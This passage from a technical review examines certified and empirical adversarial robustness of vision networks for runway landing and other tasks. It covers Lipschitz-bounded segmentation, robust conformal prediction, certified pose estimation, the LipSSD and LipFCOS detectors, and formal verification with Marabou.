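The Lipschitz method is about 600 times faster, and only it could keep up with a camera. With 80 or 120 runs, though, SegCertify certifies more pixels, by 1.3 points at ε = 0.1 and 7.5 points at ε = 0.17. SegCertify also identifies which pixels cannot change, whereas the Lipschitz figure only limits how many can, but SegCertify's guarantee holds with 99.9% probability rather than with certainty. Because SegCertify is so slow, its results cover 100 images, while the Lipschitz results cover the whole test set.

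Doubling SegCertify's network runs from 60 to 120 added only about three seconds, so most of its minute is spent on statistical tests of a million pixels. Faster code for those tests could shrink the 600-fold gap considerably, but the network runs alone would still take several seconds.

The researchers also ran both methods on the same constrained network to separate the effect of the bound from that of the network, using 128-pixel photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to beat the Lipschitz bound at ε = 0.1, which made it about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that its lead on Cityscapes comes mostly from its more accurate unconstrained network. When time does not matter, smoothing methods that use very many samples, or a diffusion model to remove the noise, still achieve the best certified accuracy.

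### Small objects

The certified figures above count every pixel equally, so roads, buildings and sky dominate them. They look very different for a class that covers few pixels. For the "person" class on Cityscapes, IoU was 47.4% without an attack, and the certificate fell quickly as ε grew:

| ε | Guaranteed IoU of the "person" class (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 |
| 0.01 | 31.8 |
| 0.025 | 21.2 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 |
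| 0.1 | 3.8 |

At ε = 0.1, the certificates cover 81.8% of all pixels but almost none of those showing people. A perturbation of that length changes each colour value by 0.014 grey levels if spread evenly over the whole image, or by 1.4 if confined to the 7-by-16-pixel box of a distant runway. The certified figures are lower limits, and real attacks may do much less damage.

The shared budget explains why small objects do badly. If an object covers n pixels, each with radius r, erasing it completely takes a perturbation of length r√n. That is about 10.6r for the 112 pixels of a distant runway and 100r for a closer one covering 10,000. The certificate therefore gets stronger as the aircraft approaches, even if the margin at each pixel stays the same. The experiments do not include runways.

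### How close attacks come, and a medical test

To see how tight their certificates are, Massena and colleagues ran three segmentation attacks on 500 of the pet images and kept the most damaging result for each image. The accuracy under attack was close to the certified accuracy for small ε, and the gap widened as ε grew. Part of the gap comes from the unreachable outputs in the calculation, which matter more for larger perturbations. The attacks may also have missed the worst perturbations.

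The paper's safety-critical example is detecting polyps in 256 × 256 pixel endoscopy images, where a missed polyp can harm the patient. It measures the false negative rate, the share of polyp pixels the network misses. At an attack budget of ε = 0.1, the certificate guarantees that this rate is no more than 61% on average. The limit rises to 77% at 0.2 and 87% at 0.3. An attacker needs an average budget of at least 0.42 to make the network miss 70% of polyp pixels, and at least 0.68 to make it miss 95%. These averages look inconsistent with the limits above, probably because some very stable images raise the average budget while fragile ones raise the average miss rate. On one stable image, the network missed 1% of the polyp and could not miss more than 14% at ε = 0.25.

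A guarantee that allows 61% of a polyp to disappear from the mask is of little use to a surgeon, and ε = 0.1 is already a tiny change. The network is fast enough for live use, at about 0.05 seconds per image. A more useful version for a live system uses the stability measure to calculate, for each connected patch labelled "polyp", how large a perturbation would be needed to change 90% of it. The same calculation would work on a runway mask and let the system flag a runway that it detects but cannot certify.

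### Prediction sets

A classifier can also express uncertainty by outputting several labels instead of one. Conformal prediction does this with a statistical guarantee and works with any classifier. It needs a score for how badly a label fits an image, and a set of labelled calibration images that the network did not train on.

Suppose we have 999 calibration images and accept an error rate of 10%. We calculate the score of each image's true label, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the 900th as the threshold. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 possible ranks. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 900, which puts the true label in the set.

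The coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so the sets could be right 99% of the time for near runways and 60% for distant ones. It also depends on new images resembling the calibration images, which an attacker's images do not.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, restore the guarantee for small perturbations. Their score for label y is

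s(x, y) = 1 − σ((f(x)_y − b) / T)

where f(x)_y is the network's output for label y, σ is the sigmoid function, and b and T are constants that the designer sets. The steepest slope of this score is 1/(4T), so a perturbation of length ε changes it by at most Lε/(4T). Adding that amount to the threshold is enough. If an image's true label was within the old threshold before the attack, it is within the new one afterwards.

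For example, if L = 1, T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the threshold rises by 0.05. If it rises from 0.55 to 0.60, and an image gives "runway" a score of 0.35, "taxiway" 0.58 and "road" 0.71, the ordinary set contains only "runway" and the robust set also contains "taxiway". A slightly tighter version shifts f(x)_y itself by Lε before applying the sigmoid, which makes the correction smaller wherever the sigmoid is flatter than at its steepest point.

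The choice of score affects how much the worst-case bound enlarges the prediction sets. The usual softmax score depends on all the outputs, so the bound must allow for an attacker who raises one and lowers all the others by the full Lε. The sigmoid score depends on only one output. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 and a 10% error rate, the robust sets had 1.72 labels on average with the sigmoid and 2.38 with softmax. Without any robustness requirement, softmax gave slightly smaller sets in a test on an ordinary ResNet-50, with 1.09 labels against 1.14.

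On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, the method gave smaller sets than rivals based on randomised smoothing and formal verification. On ImageNet, which is much harder, its sets at ε = 0.02 contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and included the right one 97.4% of the time. It took 0.012 seconds per image. The smoothing method CAS, with 1,024 noisy copies of each image, took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels, so its sets always included the right one but were uninformative. Massena and colleagues tested CAS on only 500 images because it is slow, but their own method gave almost the same result as above on a sample of that size.

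A set of 111 labels is better than one of 1,000 but still too vague for most purposes. The attack is also small, since ε = 0.02 on a 224-pixel image amounts to 0.013 grey levels per value. The sets are larger partly because the guarantee requires them to leave room for an attack, so on ordinary test images they contain the correct label more often than the required 90%.

### Auditing ordinary sets

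The alternative is to leave the prediction sets small and calculate how often they can fail under attack. For each image in a separate evaluation set, Massena and colleagues add Lε/(4T) to the score of the true label and check whether it still falls within the threshold. The share of images that pass, minus a correction for the limited number of images, is a lower limit on how often the prediction sets contain the true label under any attack of size ε. A single evaluation set is enough for every ε at once. In their experiments, they set the chance that the limits fail to hold at one in 10,000.

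The separate images are needed because the calibration images determined the threshold, so reusing them would make the result too optimistic. The paper points out a mistake of this kind in a theorem from the 2022 work that introduced robust conformal prediction, and says that a 2024 paper repeated it. On CIFAR-10, the limits from constrained networks were less pessimistic than those from CROWN, a verification tool, although CROWN ran on a smaller network designed to suit it.

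Both methods cover only ℓ2 perturbations, and the reported values of ε are small. Neither covers images from a new source. If a designer calibrates on rendered images of landing approaches and the aircraft uses a real camera, the 90% coverage guarantee no longer holds, and a Lipschitz bound at ε = 0.02 does not restore it. A set of labels also adds little when the only class is "runway". A landing system needs the runway's position and a bound on the error in that position.

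### Position from runway markings

The most direct attempt at such a guarantee is *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026), which comes from outside the Toulouse group. The method estimates a camera's pose (its position and orientation) from a single image of a flat object whose exact shape is known. One of the two test objects is a set of runway markings, scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres and viewed from 1.2 to 4 metres away. The images are black and white, and the whole marking must be in view.

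They first derive a renderer from the geometry of the camera and the markings, which turns any pose into an image. Then they train a network to recover the pose from the image, and test it on a grid of 5.8 million poses spaced 50 millimetres and 5 degrees apart. For poses between grid points, they use Lipschitz constants. If e is the largest error on the grid, η the grid spacing, and L₁ and L₂ the constants of the renderer and the network, the error at any pose is at most

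e + η(L₁L₂ + 1)

provided that different poses always give different images. If they do not, the distance between poses that look identical adds to η. Noise that flips k pixels adds a further L₂√k.

| Runway markings | Median error (10,000 test poses) | Largest error on the grid | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 128 mm | 1,963 mm | 2,033 mm |
| Orientation | 2.5° | 24.5° | 31.5° |

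The certified position error is only 3.6% above the largest measured error, but that measured error is about two metres, for a camera at most four metres from the markings. Classical geometric methods failed on some poses, whereas the network always returned an estimate. When the classical methods found an answer, they were usually more accurate, with a median error as low as 23 mm.

The certified figures also rest on doubtful constants. Santa Cruz and colleagues take L₁ to be 1 without deriving it, but a renderer that produces black-and-white images has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small camera movement can switch a pixel from 0 to 1. Their value for L₂, about 0.40, cannot be right in millimetres either. Two black-and-white images of 640 × 480 pixels are at most √307,200, or about 554, apart, so a network with that constant could change its estimate by at most about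 220 mm between any two images. That is too small a range for the network's median error of 128 mm over a region 2.8 metres deep. The constant may refer to rescaled outputs, in which case the allowance for poses between grid points is too small.

The tests could not have revealed this problem because the synthetic test poses all came from the certification grid. The team also tested the method on real images from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, but over a much narrower range of poses and again with the miniature markings.

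## Object detectors with constrained layers

The pose network in the last example needs an image that shows the whole runway marking and little else, so on a real approach an object detector must first find the runway in a much larger picture. LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, is an object detector with constrained layers. It withstands attacks far better than the ordinary detector it is based on, but it has no robustness certificate.

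### Two earlier attempts

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea*, added GroupSort activations and spectral normalisation to RetinaNet, a widely used detector, to help autonomous ships detect objects in poor camera images. The modified network did better than the standard one at moderate noise levels. This is only weak evidence about the worst case, but noise is more likely than an attack to affect a ship's camera.

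In a small project, *1-Lipschitz Layers Beyond Classification*, Tran (2024) tried to bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole detector. The detector was a miniature relative of the one behind LipSSD, for finding digits in photographs of house numbers. When the layers that were not already 1-Lipschitz used spectral normalisation, the whole network met the constraint, but its mAP was zero. With ordinary convolutions in those layers, it scored 78.7% on clean images, about the same as an unconstrained network. Under a projected gradient descent attack with ε = 0.5, it scored 58.6%, compared with 42.1% for the unconstrained network. But the ordinary convolutions raised its Lipschitz constant to about 95, so even a score lead of 1 would certify a radius of only 0.007. It also had 7 million weights, compared with 338,000 in the unconstrained network.

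Tran concluded that fully 1-Lipschitz detectors are impractical for now. A single project on one simple dataset isn't enough evidence to establish that, and the failure may be partly due to the training settings, which matter greatly for constrained classifiers. However, LipSSD also leaves part of the detector unconstrained.

### How LipSSD turns an image into boxes

LipSSD keeps the layout of SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), a 2016 detector that finds all the objects in an image in one run of the network. The image passes through a backbone, a stack of convolutions and pooling layers that turns pixels into increasingly coarse feature maps. SSD borrows its backbone from VGG16, an older image classifier. Lébé and colleagues replace the convolutions with constrained ones, mostly RKO, that cannot amplify a perturbation.

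One pooling layer can triple the length of a perturbation before it reaches the later layers, because its 3 × 3 windows overlap and give it a Lipschitz constant of 3. This factor is fixed, so a designer can allow for it, but any guarantee for the later layers shrinks to a third.

SSD makes predictions from feature maps at several depths. Each cell of a map has a few default boxes, which are fixed rectangles of different shapes centred on that cell. The original SSD has 8,732 of them for a 300-pixel image. Two small groups of convolutions, called heads, process the features around each cell. The classification head gives every default box a score for each class and one for "background". The box head gives it four numbers used to shift and resize it to fit the object.

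LipSSD constrains the classification head but leaves the box head as an ordinary convolution. A class score only has to be higher than the other class scores, but a box output has to match a particular value and sometimes has to change a lot when the image changes slightly.

A detector needs a steep box head to locate faint runways accurately, because the box must move with the runway even when the image barely changes. For example, a distant runway might be 7 pixels wide and 16 tall, and differ from the ground by 0.1 in every colour value. If it moves one pixel to the right, a column of 16 pixels changes on each side. That is 96 colour values, so the image changes by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √96, or about 1, and the box has to move by one pixel. If the contrast is only 0.02, about five grey levels, the same shift changes the image by 0.2, so the box must be able to move by five pixels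 per unit of change in the image.

The score threshold and non-maximum suppression then work as in any other detector.

Lébé and colleagues also trained SLipSSD, a version with the √(fan-out/fan-in) rescaling, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant. To check that the idea was not specific to SSD, they built LipFCOS, based on the FCOS detector. FCOS has no default boxes. At each cell of its feature maps, it predicts the box directly, together with a "centreness" score that estimates how close the cell is to the middle of an object. It combines features from several depths in a feature pyramid and processes them in two stacks of convolutions, one for classes and one for boxes. LipFCOS constrains everything except the final convolutions for the boxes and for centreness. For runways, Lébé and colleagues removed the two coarsest pyramid levels, because LARD contains only small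 objects and training was more stable without those levels.

### The attacks

All the attacks are white-box with an ℓ2 budget. Two use projected gradient descent. One increases the detector's classification error (the "class attack" in the tables below) and the other its box error (the "box attack"). Three more come from the TOG family, published in 2020, which makes a detector fabricate objects, miss them or label them wrongly. The last, DAG, also pushes objects towards wrong labels. The runway results leave out DAG and the TOG mislabelling attack because they need more than one class.

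### Results on runways

For the runway tests, Lébé and colleagues used LARD 2.0, with about 57,000 training images and 52,000 test images at the full 1024-pixel resolution. Attacking images of that size takes a lot of computation, so they attacked only a random sample of 1,000 test images. The clean scores come from the whole test set. The table gives mAP@50 in percent with ε = 1.

| Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Fabrication | Vanishing |
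|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

On clean images, LipSSD scores within 0.3 points of the ordinary SSD, and under attack it scores 19 to 42 points higher. LipFCOS gains more under attack, up to 80 points against fabrication, but loses 7.7 points on clean images.

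The attack on box positions does the most damage to all five detectors. It lowers LipSSD's score to 20.3% and LipFCOS's to 37.4%, so even LipFCOS loses more than half of its clean score. Worst-case scores are probably lower still, because the table reports each attack separately, while an attacker could choose the most damaging one for each image.

LipFCOS scores 67.1% against the class attack and 37.4% against the box attack, perhaps because its unconstrained box output has become the weak point. But LipSSD also has an unconstrained box head, and its two scores are nearly equal, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

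The sample of 1,000 images is large enough that sampling error cannot explain gaps of 20 points or more. A proportion measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of at most about 1.6 points, and mAP should behave similarly. Sampling error does matter for small differences. Lébé and colleagues note that the clean score on the sample differs from the score on the full test set, so LipFCOS's scores of 87.7% under the fabrication attack and 88.8% on clean images are too close to tell whether the attack had any effect.

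When Lébé and colleagues varied the budget of the box attack from 0 to 1, the ordinary SSD lost most of its score at small budgets, while the constrained versions declined gradually. They also examined the perturbations that make a detector report nonexistent runways. Those against SSD look mostly like unstructured noise, while those against LipSSD tend to follow runway-like structures in the image. A few images are weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the earlier result on faces, where fooling a constrained classifier meant drawing something like glasses.

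### Results on road scenes

KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for autonomous driving, has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian) and objects of many sizes. Lébé and colleagues trained on about 5,000 images and tested on about 2,000. They again resized the images to 1024 × 1024 pixels and used ε = 1.

| Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Fabrication | Vanishing | DAG | Mislabelling |
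|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 34.8 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 76.3 | 67.2 | 76.3 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 37.3 | 66.7 |
| LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

Here the constrained detectors keep most of their accuracy. LipSSD's lowest score is 65.3%, 11.5 points below its clean score, and the mislabelling attack has no measurable effect on LipFCOS. The ordinary detectors also do better here than on runways. Resolution and budget are the same in both tests, so the most likely reason is object size, since a nearby car covers far more pixels than a distant runway.

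At ε = 1, SLipSSD scores about the same as LipSSD on two of the attacks because its clean score is higher. At ε = 3, LipSSD scores higher on all the attacks. Under the vanishing attack, for example, it scores 64.9%, compared with 43.2% for SLipSSD and 1.6% for SSD. Under the box attack at the same ε, LipSSD scores 48.9% and SSD scores 7.0%.

### Everyday photographs

The constraint lowers performance far more on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. Lébé and colleagues trained on about 16,000 images and tested on 4,952, all at 300 × 300 pixels. They used larger budgets here, ε = 3 with ordinary training and ε = 5 with adversarial training. Spread evenly over the whole image, these allow changes of 1.5 and 2.5 grey levels per colour value. In the table, "Adversarial" marks detectors trained on attacked images, and "BN" marks those that kept batch normalisation.

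| ε | Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Fabrication | Vanishing | DAG | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 25.7 | 52.0 |
| 5 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 13.6 |
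| 5 | SSD, adversarial, BN | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| 5 | SSD, adversarial | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 15.1 | 38.4 |
| 5 | SLipSSD, adversarial | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 20.3 | 53.7 |

LipSSD scores 22 points lower than SSD on clean images, 56.6% against 78.7%. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robust detection is harder on a dataset like this, and that a constrained detector needs a more complex network or a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. The number of training images can't fully explain the gap, since the constrained SSDs nearly matched the ordinary one on KITTI with a third as many. Twenty classes of very varied objects probably require more general features than one kind of runway or three kinds of road user.

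A pretrained constrained backbone looks feasible because DEEL already has 1-Lipschitz ImageNet classifiers, but nobody yet knows how much it would help a detector. It would also add to the training time, which is already about twice that of SSD.

### One parameter for the trade-off

A detector's training loss has a classification part and a box part. Lébé and colleagues trained several versions of SLipSSD on Pascal VOC with different temperatures τ in the classification part. As with classifiers, lowering τ reduced the clean score and raised the score under attack.

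τ had the same effect under the box attack, although the box part of the loss contains no temperature. Lébé and colleagues suggest that τ changes the features that the backbone learns, which the box head also uses. A manufacturer could therefore make the whole detector more robust or more accurate by changing τ alone. It could not set the robustness of the positions separately, and the positions may matter more for a landing system.

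### Constraints and adversarial training

The adversarial training in the table follows Zhang and Wang's 2019 method, which trains the detector on images generated with both the class attack and the box attack, here with a training budget of ε = 1. Brau and colleagues point out that no adversarial training provides a guarantee, because the attack used in training only approximates the worst perturbation, so the training minimises a loss lower than the true worst-case loss.

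The constraint alone gave much less robustness than adversarial training. SLipSSD and the adversarially trained SSD without batch normalisation had almost the same clean score, 65.1% and 64.1%. At ε = 5, the adversarially trained SSD scored higher under every attack, including the box attack (33.3% vs 7.2%) and the vanishing attack (33.1% vs 7.3%). The more tightly constrained LipSSD might have come closer, but the comparison at ε = 5 does not include it.

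Lébé and colleagues' main claim is that the two methods complement each other. The adversarially trained SLipSSD did better than the adversarially trained SSD on all four attacks not used in training. The largest gain, 15 points, was on the mislabelling attack, which cannot happen to a detector with one class. On the attacks that could affect a runway detector, the gain was 3.6 points for fabrication and 1.6 points for vanishing. The adversarially trained SLipSSD scored 3.6 points lower on the class attack and 1.4 points lower on the box attack, both used in training, and 2.9 points lower on clean images. On these Pascal VOC results, the two detectors are therefore roughly equal for a landing camera.

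The runway and road tests do not include an adversarially trained detector. LipSSD beats an undefended SSD on runways by a wide margin, but an adversarially trained SSD might do as well or better. Comparing the two is the most useful experiment still missing, because an engineer would otherwise try adversarial training first.

### What the runway scores leave out

Every detector result above is an mAP@50, so a box can count as correct and still cut off all four runway corners that the next stage has to find. A margin around the crop would help, but the designer has to know how large to make it. The ordinary detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained did markedly worse when the required overlap was 75%, and no score at that overlap is available for the constrained detectors, on clean images or under attack.

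mAP@50 is also forgiving about false alarms. The same detector produced 80,002 boxes on a test set with 53,610 runways inside the permitted approach path, so at least 26,000 of its boxes did not match any of them. Some matched runways slightly outside the path. The score was 96.7% all the same, because false boxes with low scores come at the end of the sorted list, where they hardly change the area under the curve. A crew would care how many false runways remain at the threshold the system actually uses.

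The results are also not broken down by distance. Bougacha and colleagues planned ten images per runway for each of three distance ranges: 6,000 to 4,500 metres, 4,500 to 2,500 metres, and 2,500 to 280 metres. Roughly two-thirds of the images therefore come from more than 2.5 kilometres away, where a runway 45 metres wide appears at most 16 pixels across. These images are the easiest to attack, and an average over the whole approach doesn't show how the detector performs close to the ground. Bougacha and colleagues plan to report future results by distance. If LipSSD's 20.3% under the box attack combined almost zero at 5 kilometres with 60% at 500 metres, the engineering conclusion would be quite different than if it scored about 20% at every distance.

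All the LARD 2.0 images are synthetic. A constrained network relies less on the faint patterns that differ from one simulator to the next, so it might transfer better than an ordinary network to images from a real camera. That is a guess, and testing it would require real landing footage.

### Why the detectors have no certificate

All the scores above are empirical. Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern over the past decade, in which a proposed defence works against known attacks until a stronger or better-tuned one weakens it. Some of those defences seemed robust only because the gradients that guide an attack had vanished. Layers that preserve gradients make vanishing gradients less likely in a constrained detector, but a better attack is still possible.

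The classification half of LipSSD could in principle support a certificate. If the "runway" score exceeds the "background" score by 0.5 for some default box, and the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, then by the usual formula the box keeps its label under every perturbation shorter than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. If the box's features have passed through the overlapping pooling layer, the constant is 3 and the radius falls to 0.12.

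A perturbation can still move the box when the label is certified. Suppose the detector draws a 40 × 20 pixel box exactly around a runway, and a perturbation moves each edge inward by 2 pixels. The new box is 36 × 16 pixels and covers 576 of the original 800, so the IoU is 0.72, though the class score may not have changed. If each edge moves inward by slightly more than 3.8 pixels, the IoU falls below 0.5 and the detection counts as a miss, even though its label is certified.

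A certificate therefore needs a bound on the box outputs. Since LipSSD's box head consists of single convolutions, an engineer could calculate their spectral norms after training, but nothing in the training keeps those norms small. If the calculation showed that an edge can move by at most 10 pixels per unit of perturbation, then at ε = 0.2 each edge could move by 2 pixels, and the IoU of the 40 × 20 box would be at least 0.72. The IoU would be guaranteed to stay above 0.5 up to ε = 0.38. For a distant runway of 7 × 16 pixels, a movement of 1.4 pixels per edge could bring the IoU down to 0.5, so the guarantee would hold only up to ε = 0.14.

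Constraining the box head would improve these figures, but the gain is limited because a global Lipschitz constant has to be large enough for the detector to locate the faintest runway it must handle. If that runway has a contrast of 0.02, the constant is at least about 5 pixels per unit, as calculated above, so the certified radius for every distant runway is at most 1.4/5, or 0.28, whatever its contrast.

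SSD's box head outputs the logarithm of the box's width and height relative to the default box. The detector converts these to pixels with an exponential, which has no maximum slope, but a bound can still be calculated for a particular prediction. In the original SSD, if the width output can change by at most 0.5, a box 40 pixels wide ends up between 36.2 and 44.2 pixels. The same change moves the edges of a larger box further, so the limit in pixels has to be calculated for each box.

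### Thresholds and duplicate boxes

Even with bounds on the scores and positions, a perturbation could still change which boxes the filtering steps keep. Suppose the runway scores of two overlapping default boxes exceed their background scores by 0.50 and 0.48. The first box fits the runway well, while the second has an IoU of only 45% with it. Non-maximum suppression keeps the first and deletes the second. If a perturbation reverses their order, it deletes the first box instead, and the runway counts as missed even though neither box has moved and both scores are still above the threshold.

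The difference between the two leads depends on four scores, so if the whole class output is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of length ε can change it by up to 2ε. The bound therefore rules out a swap in the boxes' ranking only for ε below 0.01, although the label of the better box was safe up to 0.35. As in segmentation, the bound is pessimistic because it does not account for neighbouring scores tending to rise and fall together. This matters more in a detector, where one swap can decide whether the runway is found, than in segmentation, where each pixel has little effect on the result.

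With a single runway in view, an engineer could check a simpler condition, because non-maximum suppression never deletes the highest-scoring box. They could list every default box that might score highest within the perturbation budget, then prove that each would still overlap the runway by at least half and that the top score would stay above the threshold. This would guarantee that at least one good box survives. In flight, the true box is unknown, so they would compare each listed box with the detector's own box for the unperturbed image. The list could be long, since neighbouring boxes often have similar scores, and the condition would not rule out false runways elsewhere in the image. Airports with several runways, which make up most of LARD 2.0, would need a more elaborate condition.

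mAP itself is an awkward quantity to certify, because it depends on the order of all the boxes in the whole test set. Certified recall, the share of runways for which a good box provably survives, would be a more natural first target. A second figure could count the images in which no background box can cross the threshold. That second guarantee is demanding, because it depends on the smallest margin among thousands of default boxes.

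Lébé and colleagues say they do not provide a certified detector, but describe Lipschitz constraints as a promising route to one. Other techniques have already produced guarantees. Median smoothing, a relative of randomised smoothing, bounds the coordinates and classes of the boxes for ℓ2 perturbations. According to Lébé and colleagues, its developers ran the network 2,000 times for each image, which would mean 60,000 runs a second at 30 images a second.

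### Developments since July 2026

Nobody appears to have published a Lipschitz-based certificate for an object detector between LipSSD and early October 2026. The October tutorial by Brau and colleagues lists segmentation and text among the extensions of Lipschitz certificates beyond image classification, but it mentions detectors only as an example of what attacks can disrupt, by displacing or collapsing their boxes.

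*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), from the same month, uses "detection" to mean spotting manipulated inputs to a classifier, rather than locating objects. Its central result limits the margin a manipulated image can have. To change a label, an attacker must first reduce the original class's margin to zero and then build up a margin for the new class. The perturbation must be large enough to do both, so in the ℓ2 norm the margin of the manipulated image is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ minus the margin of the original. If L = 1, the original margin is 0.42 and the perturbation has length 0.5, the manipulated image can have a margin of at most 0.29. A system could treat images with margins that low as suspect. For a runway detector, the same method might flag a doubtful "runway" label, but it would not limit how far the box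 had moved.

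## Comparison with verifying a network after training

No Lipschitz-based certificate exists for a runway detector, but researchers have used formal verification to prove limited robustness properties of such detectors. Formal verification checks whether any allowed perturbation of a given image can make a trained network fail in a given way. It does not change the weights, and it can handle changes such as a shift in brightness, which an ℓ2 bound covers badly. The computation takes seconds to many minutes per image.

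### From a network to a set of constraints

Take a device that reads one number x and reports "runway" whenever

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

is above zero. At x = 0 the score is 0.5, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.4 in x can alter the report. The perturbation becomes the constraint −0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.4. The additions and multiplications are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. If a ReLU's input h lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the solver gives it a switch d, equal to 0 or 1, and requires its output z to satisfy

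z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u·d, z ≤ h − l(1 − d)

When d = 1, these constraints force z = h, and when d = 0, they force z = 0 and h ≤ 0. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes this encoding for networks used in aircraft maintenance. The last constraint, g(x) ≤ 0, represents failure. Any solution to the full set of constraints gives a counterexample, an allowed input that makes the network fail. If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property.

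The score is 0.5 − x for x ≥ 0 and 0.5 + x for x ≤ 0, so it is at least 0.1 whenever |x| ≤ 0.4.

### Why exact answers take so long

Given enough time, a complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem it solves is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This is because ReLUs can imitate logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is "a and b", and 1 − a is "not a", so any logical formula can be turned into a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 would break the imitation, but the query can rule them out by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 for each input x, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether any logical formula can be made true, and every known method for deciding that takes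 exponential time in the worst case.

A network with 8,000 ReLUs has up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but a solver doesn't have to check them all. Many neurons stay on or stay off for every allowed perturbation, so the solver doesn't need to split on them. For the rest, it picks a neuron, splits the problem into an "on" half and an "off" half, and discards a half as soon as a quick bound proves it safe. Verification gets harder with larger perturbations, which leave more neurons undecided, and with larger images, which usually need more neurons. A LARD image has about 3,000 times as many input values as the 32-pixel greyscale images in the taxiing study below.

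### Bounds instead of exact answers

An incomplete verifier only computes a bound, so its result is either "proved" or "unknown". The simplest is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron. In the formulation that *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses, a layer Wx + b turns intervals with centres c and half-widths r into intervals with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval.

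In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 0.4. IBP bounds them separately, although they cannot both be 0.4 at once, so it only proves that g is at least 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Linear relaxation keeps the connection between them by replacing each ReLU with a straight line above it. Here the lines are 0.5x + 0.2 and −0.5x + 0.2, x cancels when we add them, and g is at least 0.1. CROWN, the best-known method of this type, carries such lines back from the output to the input. According to Ducoffe, this takes at least as much computation as a backward pass through the network.

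Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of this network's two layers also gives a bound that is too loose. Each constant is √2, so the product is 2, and the bound allows a change of 0.4 to lower the score by 0.8. If we compute |x| with orthogonal layers and GroupSort instead, the product is 1 and the bound guarantees a score of at least 0.1, which is the exact minimum. Constraining the network in advance makes this easily computed bound tight, whereas verification after training has to work with whatever network training produced.

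### A classifier for taxiing aircraft

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) verified a prototype classifier trained on images from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights for its autonomous taxi, take-off and landing project. The classifier labels a 32 × 32 greyscale crop as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this network in a product.

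The solver, Marabou, accepts ranges on a network's inputs, so the researchers represented brightness as an added input, b, that raises or lowers every pixel equally. They fixed the image and let b vary between −β and β. Contrast works the same way, with an input that multiplies each pixel's distance from an average value. In each case, only one input varies instead of 1,024. Their definition of brightness does not limit pixel values to the range from black to white, so the proofs do not cover overexposed images that have lost detail.

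A counterexample for one noise level is also a counterexample for every higher level. Using this fact settled 59% of the noise and brightness queries without calling the Marabou solver, but the rest took 13,231 calls. The time limit was 6.25 hours for a query and 80 hours for an image, and 48 of the 1,145 images exceeded it.

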